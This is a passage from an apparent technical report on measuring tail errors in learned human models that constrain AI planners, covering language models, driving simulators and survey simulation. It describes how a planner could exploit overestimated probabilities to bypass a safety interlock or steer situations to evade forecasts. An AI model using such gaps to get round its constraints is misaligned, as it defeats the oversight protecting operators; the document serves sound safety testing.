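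Below these limits, a model's estimate comes from how it generalises. A neural network calculates the probability of the bypass from weights fitted to other actions. Two networks that started from different random weights can give very different probabilities for it, even if they agree on everything that can be checked against the log. Cohen and colleagues describe an idealised Bayesian imitator that assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and different predictions afterwards. Both fit the records equally well, so their relative probabilities depend only on the imitator's prior assumptions, and more records of the same kind would not change them.

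### Comparing stated and observed rates

Within the limits set by counting, testers can begin with the held-out records. For each decision, they list every available action with its estimated probability. They then group the actions by estimate, for example from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ and from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. The sum of the model's probabilities in each group is the expected number of times people took an action from that group. Dividing this expected number by the observed number gives the group's overall tail ratio. The sum has to include actions that nobody took, because they supply most of the expected number.

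Pooling actions as well as decisions makes it possible to test smaller probabilities. Suppose the model gives 50 moves a probability near 10⁻⁴ in each of a million held-out Go positions. If the model is accurate, people should have played about 5,000 of these moves. For 50 moves per position with probabilities near 10⁻⁶, the expected number is about 50, enough to estimate the group's average rate to within about 30%. For moves near 10⁻⁸, the expected number is half a move, which is too few for a useful comparison.

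Allen and colleagues developed a formal version for forecasts of numerical quantities. A forecast is *tail calibrated* if, as the threshold for an extreme outcome rises, outcomes exceed it as often as the forecast predicts and by the predicted amounts. Actions have no numerical order, but a tester can rank them by the model's surprise, −ln p̂(a). A threshold of 9.2 then marks the actions with estimated probabilities below 10⁻⁴. The tester checks whether the surprise of people's actions exceeds this threshold as often as the model predicts and by the predicted amounts.

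A model can have a good average score and still be badly wrong about rare events, as a rainfall study by Allen and colleagues shows. They compared methods of correcting a European weather forecast, using 81,548 one-day forecasts and observations from 112 stations. Two of the methods differed only in the type of distribution they assumed for rainfall. The one with the lighter-tailed distribution had an average score about 1% better, but it badly underestimated heavy rain, while the other was reasonably well calibrated there. A forecaster who relied on the average score would therefore have picked the method that was worse for heavy rain. The highest threshold was 15 mm, which about 1 observation in 200 exceeds, so the study had roughly 400 such events, more than anyone has for an action with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

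Neither ordinary calibration nor tail calibration guarantees the other. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore adds a separate penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss.

Even a group that passes the comparison can contain serious errors, because underestimates and overestimates cancel. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 actions a probability of 10⁻⁵, but people take half of them at twice that rate and never take the rest. The observed rate for the group matches the model's prediction, yet 500 of the actions have an infinite tail ratio. A planner chooses the actions with the highest rewards, not a random sample of the group, and those may all be ones that people never take.

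Allen and colleagues deal with a related problem by repeating their checks within subsets of the forecasts. Someone testing a human model could split each group by reward, to see whether the estimates hold for the actions the planner would favour. They could also split each group by whether an action disables a safeguard. Each split leaves fewer occurrences to count, which raises the lowest probability that the comparison can test.

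Held-out records also reveal underestimates more readily than overestimates, for a mathematical reason. Averaged over the actions people take, the logarithm of the tail ratio is

E_p[ln(p̂/p)] = −KL(p‖p̂)

which is never positive. On average, then, actions drawn from human records are ones that the model has underestimated, even if it has overestimated thousands of others. There is a practical reason as well. In 30,000 decisions, or about three weeks, at least one shutdown will occur with a probability of 95%, whereas the model gives this only a 3% chance. The shutdown will appear near the top of any list of the model's biggest surprises, and a tester who had never thought about shutdowns will notice it. An overestimated action leaves no entry in the log.

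To find overestimates, a tester has to choose actions using the model. The same logarithm, averaged over actions sampled from the model, equals KL(p̂‖p), which is never negative. The remaining tests therefore use actions to which the model gives positive probability, whether or not anybody has taken them.

### Simulated people with known probabilities

If the people are artificial, the tester knows every true probability. LeBrun and colleagues tested language models this way. They trained a network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated it as the speaker of an artificial language, whose sentence probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new networks on a million sentences sampled from the first one and compared the estimated and true probabilities of 500,000 fresh sentences. They measured error as the difference between the two log probabilities, which is the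 logarithm of the tail ratio. They found overestimates among sentences they had altered to make them ill-formed.

Designers of a human-regularised planner could do the same with simulated operators. They would write a policy that includes rare shutdowns and even rarer bypasses, generate a year of logs from it, and train a human model on them exactly as they would on real logs. They could then calculate the tail ratio of every action, including those that never appeared in the logs.

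They would still have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of losses with an adjustable parameter α. Above α = 1.5, underestimating a probability by some factor gives a larger loss than overestimating it by the same factor, and below 1.5 it gives a smaller one. The paper also adds a small constant to keep the loss finite when an estimate is zero. Without that constant, and with the paper's weighting that makes the loss depend only on the tail ratio k, the two errors on the production line have the following losses.

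| Loss | Formula | Shutdown, k = 0.01 | Bypass, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | k − 1 − ln k | 3.6 | 992 |
| α = 1.5 | 2√k + 2/√k − 4 | 16 | 59 |
| α = 2 | 1/k − 1 + ln k | 94 | 5.9 |

The formula for α = 1 is the training loss formula without the factor p. That factor makes the bypass error negligible in training, and without it the bypass counts for far more than the shutdown. The formula for α = 2 is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is common in research on rare outputs of language models. Researchers in that field mostly want to avoid underestimating how often a model does harm. For a human model, the danger is instead overestimating the probability of a harmful action, because this gives the planner access to that action. Testers concerned with safety should therefore choose α below 1.5.

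Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because simulated operators may be easier to model than real ones. LeBrun and colleagues deliberately used an artificial speaker of the same type as some of the networks they tested, and they expected the task to be easier than learning a real language. Real operators tire, follow local habits and respond to things that the log doesn't record. A simulator built from a neural network also gives every action some probability, whereas there are things real people would never do. Testers should therefore forbid a few actions outright in the simulated policy and check what probability the human model gives them.

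### Searching for actions the model rates too high

A planner with a strong enough reward will search for dangerous actions that the human model makes probable enough to be worth taking, and testers can run the same search first. If actions come from a short list, testers can read off the model's probability for every prohibited action in a wide range of situations and look at the highest values. This is harder when an action is a long text or a series of commands. An operator could bypass an interlock through thousands of different sequences, each with a tiny probability, and the tester needs their total. Plain sampling from the model would need about 1.6 million samples to measure a total of 10⁻⁵ to within 50%.

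*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) provides a benchmark for this kind of problem. The task is to estimate how often a given token is the top prediction of a small language model on random inputs. To obtain reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each of three models on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight input types. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

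The better methods used *importance sampling*. Instead of sampling from the model, the tester samples from another distribution g that produces the event E more often, and corrects for this by weighting each sample:

p̂(E) = E_g[(p̂(x)/g(x)) · 1(x is in E)]

Here 1(x is in E) equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. If half of g's samples bypass the interlock, with the different bypasses in the same proportions as under the model, each bypass counts for 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1. A hundred samples would then contain about 50 bypasses and estimate the total probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 20%. However, if g produces only some of the ways to bypass the interlock, the estimate will usually be too low, and if it produces none, the estimate is zero.

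Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolation, which needs no examples of the event. They recorded the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation in their tests, but they point out that it must fail if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, because nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output. The probability is still easy to estimate in that case by treating the output as random.

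Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same benchmark, with results less favourable to importance sampling. Its estimates for the rarest tokens often fell to zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in the field would not know. Extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, just as five successive events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, have a joint probability of 1 in 100,000. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered. Their method was ahead or level when the loss function penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, and extrapolation was ahead when it penalised underestimates much more.

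This benchmark covers single tokens and random inputs. A planner's designers more often need the probability of a whole course of action in a given situation, which newer methods estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) obtain the distribution for importance sampling by altering a chatbot's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their baseline results also show how much a small test can miss. For Llama-3.1-8B, a safety-trained model, 1.6% of 313 harmful requests led to a harmful answer when they took only the most likely response, but 74% led to at least one when they sampled 10,000 responses per request.

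The method of Liu and colleagues doesn't require altering the model. It generates many partial outputs, pausing at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It then copies outputs from the sparse groups and discards some from the crowded ones, dividing each group's probability among the outputs that remain in it. For example, a partial output that stands for 1% of the probability might become ten copies that stand for 0.1% each. The estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups can make it unreliable. An estimator could return zero in 99 of 100 runs and a hundred times the true value in the other, and its average would still be correct even though every individual estimate was far off.

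The result can change sharply with how the situation is described. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request, not meant to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a human model behaves similarly, a safe estimate for one description of a jammed machine may not hold for another. A tester therefore needs the highest probability across all the situations the planner will meet, which may number in the millions.

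*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability of a behaviour on a modest set of queries and uses the highest values to forecast the maximum in a much larger set. For instance, if the highest bypass probability is about 10⁻⁷ among 100 situations and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, and the pattern continues, it will be about 10⁻³ among a million. The forecast assumes that the later situations resemble the tested ones. A planner that can influence its circumstances may break this assumption by bringing about the situations in which the human model assigns bypass the highest probability.

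All these methods estimate p̂, the probability the model gives to an event. None of them measures p, how often people do the same thing. To calculate a tail ratio, a tester still needs a bound on p, either from counting or from other knowledge of the people concerned.

### Asking people about the model's tail

When actions are too rare to count reliably in the data, testers have to rely on people's judgement. A tester can sample actions from the human model's tail, describe the situations, and ask experienced operators whether they or their colleagues would ever act that way. Suppose that actions with estimated probabilities below 10⁻⁴ together make up 1% of the model's probability, and that the operators reject 40% of the sampled ones. If the operators are right, the model gives about 0.4% of its probability to actions that people would not take.

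A blind comparison gives more precise information. The tester mixes rare actions sampled from the model with an equal number that people took, removes the labels, and asks judges to guess the source of each. If the two tails have the same total probability, an action with a tail ratio of 1,000 is a thousand times as likely to have come from the model as from a person, so judges who state their odds are estimating the tail ratio. The tester can also use the real actions to measure how often judges reject things that people do. Many Go players would probably have rejected Lee's move 78 if they had seen it unlabelled.

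Judges are least reliable at the smallest probabilities. Fan Hui's remark that no experienced human would have played move 37 is consistent with a probability of either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸. Dangerous actions may also be missing from the sample. The bypass makes up only a thousandth of the tail in this example, so judges would have to see about 3,000 actions sampled from the tail for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers can reduce that number by sampling more heavily from actions that earn a high reward or disable a safeguard. They would then correct for the heavier sampling with importance weights.

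Operators may also deny shortcuts they take, particularly if their employer is asking. The tester would then mistake an accurate estimate for an overestimate. Anonymous answers would help, and so would maintenance records, since a bypassed interlock may show signs of tampering even when the operating log has no entry.

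## Errors measured in trained human models

Researchers have measured errors in small probabilities most precisely in artificial languages. For real drivers and survey respondents, they can compare a model's output only with counts of what people did.

### Rare sentences in an artificial language

In the artificial-language test described earlier, LeBrun and colleagues used a GPT2-medium network to generate the sentences. They sampled at a temperature of 0.85, which slightly favours likelier words, to bring the language's predictability closer to that of real text. Some of the networks that learned the language used GPT2 designs, and one was an LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. After training on a million sentences, these networks gave most new sentences too little probability. The shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, even as a proportion of their true probability.

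The log tail ratio averages −KL(p‖p̂) over genuine sentences, so some shortfall was inevitable. But this does not mean the error had to be large or grow with rarity.

The perplexity scores give a rough idea of the size of the errors. GPT2-medium scored 25.42 on the artificial language after training on a million sentences and 21.60 after training on 30 million. Over a sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), that difference compounds to a factor of about 26 in probability. The better model still underestimated the probability of most sentences, so the first model's average tail ratio at that length must have been below about 1/26.

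For the larger training run, LeBrun and colleagues sampled 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds. The error fell at first and then levelled off for most of the distribution. GPT2-large did only slightly better than GPT2-medium, with a perplexity of 21.32, and the LSTM did much worse. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, far more than these 30 million sentences contain, so the experiment doesn't show where the error would settle today.

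Training GPT2-medium repeatedly on the same million sentences did not correct its estimates for unseen sentences, which stayed too low. By about the fifth pass, it gave the training sentences, including rare ones, almost exactly the right probabilities. The same pattern is likely in a planner's human model, because most rare actions never appear in the records it is trained on.

A model that gives genuine sentences too little probability must give other sequences too much. To find those sequences, LeBrun and colleagues applied 30 random edits in succession to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored all 15 million results with the GPT2-medium trained on 30 million sentences. The model's estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more. It also gave too much probability to strings of random tokens, but not to common sentences.

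When a genuine sentence and a scrambled one had the same low true probability, the network underestimated the probability of the genuine sentence and overestimated that of the scrambled one. On the production line, the same two errors gave the bypass a higher predicted probability than the shutdown.

LeBrun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pretrained network as the artificial speaker, and with sampling at a temperature of 1. They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on the artificial language instead of training new ones. In each case, the trained networks underestimated the probability of rare genuine sentences. When they varied the temperature between 0.70 and 1.15, the errors were larger for the more predictable languages. This suggests that errors may also be larger in models of routine work, where people do the same thing almost every minute, but results about sentences are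 only weak evidence about machine operators.

A rare sentence also differs from a rare action such as a shutdown, which is a single choice. One sentence from the artificial language, about how "the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis", has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, but its roughly 15 tokens have an average probability of about 1 in 15 each. A small error at every token can therefore add up to a large error for the sentence. LeBrun and colleagues checked whether this accumulation explained their result. The errors on long sentences were larger than the average error per token multiplied by the length, so accumulation can't be the only cause.

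The study dates from 2022, and its largest network is tiny compared with current models, so its exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) provides a recent parallel outside human behaviour, in language models that learned to generate graphs (sets of points joined by links). On one dataset, the rank correlation between pattern frequencies in the training data and in the output was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. Across datasets, rare patterns that never appeared in the output made up 13% to 22% of the rare group's total frequency, compared with less than 1% for the other groups. Part of this gap could be sampling noise, because any finite output will miss some rare patterns and put others in the wrong order, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

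### Smoothing and the output layer

The suspicion that language models go wrong in the tail is older than these measurements. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) called the tail unreliable and recommended cutting it off when generating text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offered an explanation. They treat a language model as a mixture:

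p̂(a) = λ · p(a) + (1 − λ) · u(a)

Here u is close to a uniform distribution over all words, and λ is close to 1. Training encourages such a mixture because the loss on a word, −ln p̂(a), goes to infinity as the word's estimated probability goes to zero. Developers often train a language model on each text only once, so nearly every step uses text the network has not seen before. A network that ruled words out would eventually incur an enormous loss when one of them appeared, and it can avoid this by leaving a little probability on every word.

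Smoothing can reproduce the model's error for the bypass on the production line, but not its error for the shutdown. Suppose the operators have 1,000 possible actions and the model spreads a fraction λ = 1% of its probability evenly over them. Each action then receives at least 10⁻⁵, which is the model's estimate for the bypass. The estimate for the shutdown would be 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, only 9% above the true rate. In a single decision, smoothing can't reduce any probability by more than a fraction λ of its value, so the hundredfold underestimate of the shutdown must have a different cause.

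The factor λ applies at every step of a sequence. If smoothing takes 10% of the probability from each word of a 20-word sentence, the sentence keeps about an eighth of its true probability. A scrambled sentence gains probability, because smoothing gives too much to words that people would never use in those positions. Smoothing therefore fits both findings of LeBrun and colleagues.

Hewitt and colleagues present the mixture as an idealisation and didn't measure λ. They also assume that smoothing is weaker where many words are plausible, and call this probably their most tenuous assumption. LeBrun and colleagues' temperature experiment gives some support to this assumption, since the networks' errors were smaller in the more varied languages.

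Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, examine another source of error, the *softmax bottleneck*. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of d numbers, h. It multiplies h by a fixed vector w for each word to get the word's score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For any two words a and b,

ln(p̂(a)/p̂(b)) = (w_a − w_b) · h

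If the two vectors are nearly the same, the two words have nearly the same probability in every context. GPT-2 XL has about 50,000 tokens and only 1,600 numbers in h, so it can't adjust every token's probability independently. Its table of log probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, has rank at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, as researchers suspect, some error will remain however much text the model learns from.

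The shutdown and the bypass both respond to a jammed machine, so a network might learn similar vectors for them. For the shutdown to be 10,000 times as likely as the bypass, the right-hand side of the equation would have to be 9.2, which is hard to reach if the vectors are nearly identical. However, this limit matters only when there are more actions than entries in h. A model that chooses among 50 actions can usually express any distribution over them, while one that writes its actions as text has the same bottleneck as a chatbot.

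Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the result with GPT-2 XL's predictions for the word after "Taylor", where some implausible continuations rank above plausible ones, so no threshold could separate them. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the tail errors of language models to several causes, of which the bottleneck is the easiest to define mathematically.

They also prove that limited underestimation implies limited overestimation. Suppose p̂(b) is at least e^(−δ) · p(b) for every action b. The actions other than a then hold at least e^(−δ) · (1 − p(a)) of the model's probability, and what remains for a exceeds p(a) by at most

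(1 − e^(−δ)) · (1 − p(a)) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

This bound is of little use for very small probabilities. When the model underestimates the probability of the shutdown a hundredfold, e^(−δ) is 0.01, so the bound allows it to overestimate another action's probability by as much as 0.99. To guarantee that the model assigns no more than 10⁻⁵ to an action people never take, designers would have to know that it underestimates no action's probability by more than about 0.001%, and no training method comes close to that accuracy.

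### Drivers and their crashes

Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation need simulated drivers that make mistakes as often as human drivers do. Their models have made mistakes too often or too rarely, depending on how the models were built.

The older models follow hand-written rules for keeping a distance and changing lanes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that such rules cannot generate realistic dangerous events, because their designers wrote them for traffic without crashes. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) compared rule-based traffic with traffic modelled on recorded driving. In each kind of traffic, a simple driving program completed five million 400-metre runs, about 1.2 million miles in total. It had no accidents in the rule-based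 traffic and 276 in the traffic modelled on recorded driving.

Neither count is strong evidence by itself. Human drivers crash about once in a million miles, so a run of 1.2 million miles would often contain no crash even if the simulation were accurate. The design of the rule-based traffic, however, does show that it underestimates crashes. The 276 accidents amount to more than 200 times the average human rate, but a program was driving the car involved, and the roads may have been riskier than average.

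Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, could compare their model's crash rate with a real one. They recorded traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and trained a neural network to predict the next movements of all the vehicles together. The network reproduced ordinary driving well, including speeds, distances between vehicles and how drivers gave way. In dangerous situations, however, its predictions led to unrealistically high crash rates, which Yan and colleagues attribute to training data that was overwhelmingly normal driving.

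They added a second network that pushes vehicles apart when the first predicts a collision, and report that this reduced the error in measures such as the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. The original network's drivers must therefore have crashed far more often than real ones. The real drivers crashed 1.21 times per 10,000 km, and the simulation moves in steps of 0.4 seconds. If vehicles average 25 km/h, a realistic model has to be precise enough that a driver crashes only about once in three million steps.

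The completed simulator had a crash rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, against 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in reality. This agreement does not show how accurate the network's own small probabilities are, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the simulator until the two figures matched. Whenever the network predicts a collision, the simulator lets it happen with some probability and otherwise prevents it. They guessed this probability, ran the simulation, multiplied the guess by the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one, and repeated the procedure. They then adjusted the probability for each type of crash to match police reports. They did not calibrate the severity of the crashes or the distances in near misses, so the good agreement there is better evidence. But the study counts any two vehicles less than 10 metres apart as a near miss, and that is not rare at a roundabout.

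A high crash rate also doesn't prove that the network overestimates reckless choices. Small errors in position can accumulate until two vehicles touch, or one vehicle's odd movement can push others into situations the training data never covered. Yan and colleagues give both as reasons why such simulations go wrong.

Later work still relies on calibration. The 2025 paper on behavioural safety assessment added human errors to rule-based traffic and set their probabilities so that the simulated crashes matched several years of Michigan records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that even a simulation with realistic driving may get the rate of dangerous events wrong, because such events are rare in the data. It assumes that the crashes from each kind of error rise in proportion to how often drivers make it, which would let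 engineers use crash statistics to estimate the probability of an error they have seldom or never observed.

For single actions, the best measurements in these studies cover much milder events. In *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*, Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how hard a driver accelerates or brakes when following another car. Their data came from highD, a set of drone recordings from six sections of German motorway. To test the extremes, they had each model predict quantiles, such as the acceleration that a driver exceeds only 1 time in 1,000. The *quantile loss* for this value weights each unit of underprediction 999 times as heavily as each unit of overprediction, so its average is lowest at the true quantile.

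The model with the best score for typical behaviour, a flexible method that learns all the quantiles together, was among the worst at the extremes. Its loss at the 99.9% level was four times that of the best method, which trains a separate network for each quantile. Tee and colleagues suggest this is because their training procedure picks quantile levels at random and so hardly ever picks one above 99.9%. A model that assumed a bell curve came within 2% of the best method at the median, but its loss was 44% higher for the hardest braking, at the 0.1% level. Yan and colleagues' network also describes each driver's next movement with a bell curve, which may contribute to its trouble in dangerous situations.

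These losses don't show whether a model's extremes were too mild or too violent. The experiment also didn't reach the far tail. Tee and colleagues concentrated on levels such as 99% because they could not estimate more extreme ones accurately from their data. The recordings contain 25 readings a second, so even a one-in-1,000 reading occurs every 40 seconds on average.

### People simulated by language models

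Some researchers use language models to predict how groups of people would answer a survey or choose in an experiment. Such a model could also serve as the human model for a planner. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Each model had to predict what share of a group picked each option. Its score is

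100 · (1 − TV(p, p̂)/TV(p, uniform))

where TV is the total variation distance, and the denominator is an average over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an equal share for every option scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than equal shares. Larger models generally did better, so newer ones may well have improved on these results, since the strongest models in the test date from early 2025.

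Hu and colleagues tested whether post-training makes predicted answers too uniform by comparing 13 base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The advantage shrank steadily as human answers became more divided, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. Using a statistical decomposition, they estimated that post-training had a direct benefit of 6.46 points and a loss of 1.74 points from narrower answers, so it improved predictions on average.

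Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly from the network but asked the instruction-trained models to write out percentages, which gave better predictions for those models. Some of the difference in spread between the two groups could therefore come from this difference in method. A planner with a KL penalty normally uses the network's probabilities, and a written percentage seldom distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

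There is also a theoretical reason to expect narrowing. Developers often post-train a chatbot with a reward and a KL penalty, which makes it a planner of the kind described earlier. In the ideal case, with a β of 0.1, an answer's probability relative to another's falls by a factor of 148 if its reward is 0.5 lower. A common human answer with a low reward can therefore end up in the tail. Designers who use a post-trained chatbot as their human model are regularising the planner towards a policy already optimised for a different reward.

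Some of the SimBench results fit this account. On questions about manipulative attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and how funny people find jokes, the best models did very poorly, often worse than if they had predicted an equal share for every answer. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training may suppress unusual or disapproved views. The score doesn't record the direction of an error, though, so it can't confirm that the models gave disapproved answers too little probability. The models also predicted people's opinions better than their choices in gambles and moral dilemmas, and a planner needs to predict choices.

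Adapting a model to people does not always narrow its answers. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, kept more of the base model's variety. But it scored 8.5, against 16.6 for the instruction-trained Llama of the same size, so a model can have a more realistic spread of answers and still put the probability on the wrong ones.

### Which errors recur

The studies reach very different depths of rarity, which limits how far one can support another.

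| Human behaviour | Rarity tested | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in an artificial language (LeBrun and colleagues) | Below 10⁻¹⁷ for many sentences | Genuine sentences too low, scrambled ones too high |
| Crashes in a learned traffic model (Yan and colleagues) | About 3 × 10⁻⁷ per step | Far too high before correction |
| Acceleration and braking (Tee and colleagues) | 10⁻³ per reading | Worse fit at the extremes, direction unknown |
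| Survey answers and choices (Hu and colleagues) | Whole percentages, mostly | Too little spread after post-training on divided questions |

Models of both language and driving have overestimated the probability of things that people avoid. Their training data contained almost only competent behaviour, so the probabilities they gave to incompetent behaviour depended on how the networks generalised. The production line's logs have the same gap, because they contain no bypasses. However, bypassing an interlock is deliberate, unlike most scrambled sentences and crashes, and none of these studies measured how models estimate the probability of deliberate acts that people almost never commit.

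The evidence that learned models underestimate rare but legitimate behaviour comes mainly from language. Rule-based traffic simulations also underestimate crashes, but that is because their designers left crashes out. The survey results concern the average spread of the answers, which can be too small even when rare answers get too much probability. Suppose people choose among four options as follows.

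| Option | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 15% |
| C | 19.99% | 4.9% |
| D | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The model's answers vary much less than people's, with an entropy of 0.62 nats against 1.03, yet it overestimates the probability of option D tenfold. D contributes less than 0.0005 of the total variation distance of 0.30. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 and a reward that ranks D first would choose D every time if it sampled from this model, and one time in ten if it sampled from the true policy.

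## When the model underestimates: legitimate actions the planner cannot take

A human model that gives a legitimate action too little probability can stop a planner from taking that action even when the reward is right. Suppose a bearing on the production line is about to fail. The operators can't see this, so they would shut the line down at their usual rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions. The planner's reward uses a temperature sensor and scores a shutdown 1 higher than carrying on, which is the full width of its scale. But the human model gives a shutdown a probability of 1 in a million.

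### How a low estimate bars an action

Under a KL penalty, the low estimate raises the reward the shutdown needs. With β = 0.08 and the true policy, the shutdown would become as likely as carrying on once its advantage reached 0.74. With the model's estimate, the advantage would have to reach 1.1, which is more than the scale allows. At the 21% rate calculated earlier, the planner would still stop the line after about five minutes on average.

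A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is much slower. With its cap of 1 in 10,000, it takes about a week on average to stop the line, compared with 100 minutes under the true policy's cap. A planner with a support threshold above one in a million never stops the line.

A planner can also miss an action because its search never considers it. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy program evaluated at most 30 actions per player, taken from those its human model rated most likely. It could not choose an action missing from that list, however high the reward or weak the penalty. If a planner on the production line drew 30 candidates at random from its human model, the shutdown would be among them about 3 times in 100,000. Correcting the estimate would raise this only to 3 in 1,000, so designers who fix the model may see little change until they also fix the search.

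When two actions earn the same reward, a planner with a KL penalty keeps the ratio between their probabilities in the human model, so weakening the penalty does not make an underestimated action more likely relative to the other. *SAGE* (2026) describes this effect in language models, where a KL penalty leads training to neglect rare but correct solutions.

### Which legitimate actions are most exposed

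Emergency actions are appropriate only in rare situations, so a log contains few examples of them. Suppose now that smoke appears on the line in 1 of 8,000 decisions, or about every five and a half days, and that operators shut the line down 80% of the time when there is smoke and never when there isn't. Their average shutdown rate is still 1 in 10,000. A model that has this average right but does not account for smoke will underestimate the probability of a shutdown by a factor of 8,000 whenever there is smoke.

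Refusals can also be missing from the records because of how developers collect them. An operator who declines an unsafe instruction may leave no entry in the log, or only an unfinished task. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used 25 demonstrations, all successful, for each task with a simulated robotic hand. A human model trained on such records has no example of anybody stopping halfway.

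Expert insights depend on planning that a network may fail to reproduce. Jacob and colleagues report that the strongest of a series of chess networks, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, plays clearly worse than those players in most types of game. Adding search improved prediction by 1.1 percentage points for players rated around 1900, but by only 0.5 for 1500 and 0.2 for 1100. These gains concern only the most likely move, but they suggest that pure imitation misses more of what stronger players do.

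A planner can underuse a minority practice even when the practice appears often enough in the records. Suppose 1 operator in 100 clears a jam with a hand tool while the others reverse the belt, and both methods work equally well. If the model gives the hand tool a probability of 1 in 1,000, a planner with a KL penalty will use it in about 1 jam in 1,000, whatever the value of β.

All of this is inference from how records arise. Measurements of the error for emergency actions and refusals are hard to find.

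### Finding out why an estimate is low

A tester should first check whether the problem comes from the human model or from a reward that ranks shutdowns low. The tester can raise the shutdown's probability in the human model by hand, recompute the planner's policy and see whether it changes. If it doesn't, the problem is in the reward or the search.

If the policy does change, the low estimate has three possible explanations. The action may really be rare, in which case the model is right and only the constraint limits the planner. The action may be rare on average but common in the present situation, which the model does not distinguish from ordinary ones. Or the model may underestimate the action everywhere.

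| Explanation | People's probability now | Model's estimate now | Shutdowns in a year: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is rare | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 53 / 53 |
| The model overlooks the smoke | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 53 / 53 |
| The model is wrong everywhere | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 / 53 |

A year's total of shutdowns is enough to expose a model that is wrong everywhere. A model that leaves out smoke can still predict the total correctly, so the tester has to split the log by situation. Smoke appears in about 66 decisions a year, and the log would contain 53 shutdowns from those decisions. If smoke made no difference to the operators, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 46,000. A few emergencies can therefore reveal the error, provided that the tester thinks of smoke. In practice, the tester can find such a feature by starting from the recorded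 shutdowns and looking for what the moments before them have in common.

Sometimes the log doesn't record the feature. Operators can smell smoke, but a model that receives only belt speeds and temperatures may have no way to detect it. Its estimate of 1 in 10,000 is then correct given its inputs. A better network would not help, so the designers need to add another sensor.

If the human model is a language model, the tester can add a sentence to the description saying that there is smoke. If the estimated probability of a shutdown then rises a lot, the model has learned what people do about smoke but didn't infer that there was any from the other readings. If the estimate stays low, the tester can run a drill with real operators. If they also carry on, the shutdown really is rare in that situation.

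### Overconfidence far from the records

Rudner and colleagues show how badly a human model can fail in unfamiliar situations. Their model describes each robot movement with a bell curve centred on a preferred action μ, with a variance σ² for how far the expert might depart from it. They found that a neural network trained on demonstrations gives a fairly small variance near the recorded situations and a variance close to zero elsewhere, so its predictions are most certain where it has the least evidence.

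A planner whose average action lies a distance d from μ pays a KL charge that includes the term

d² / (2σ²)

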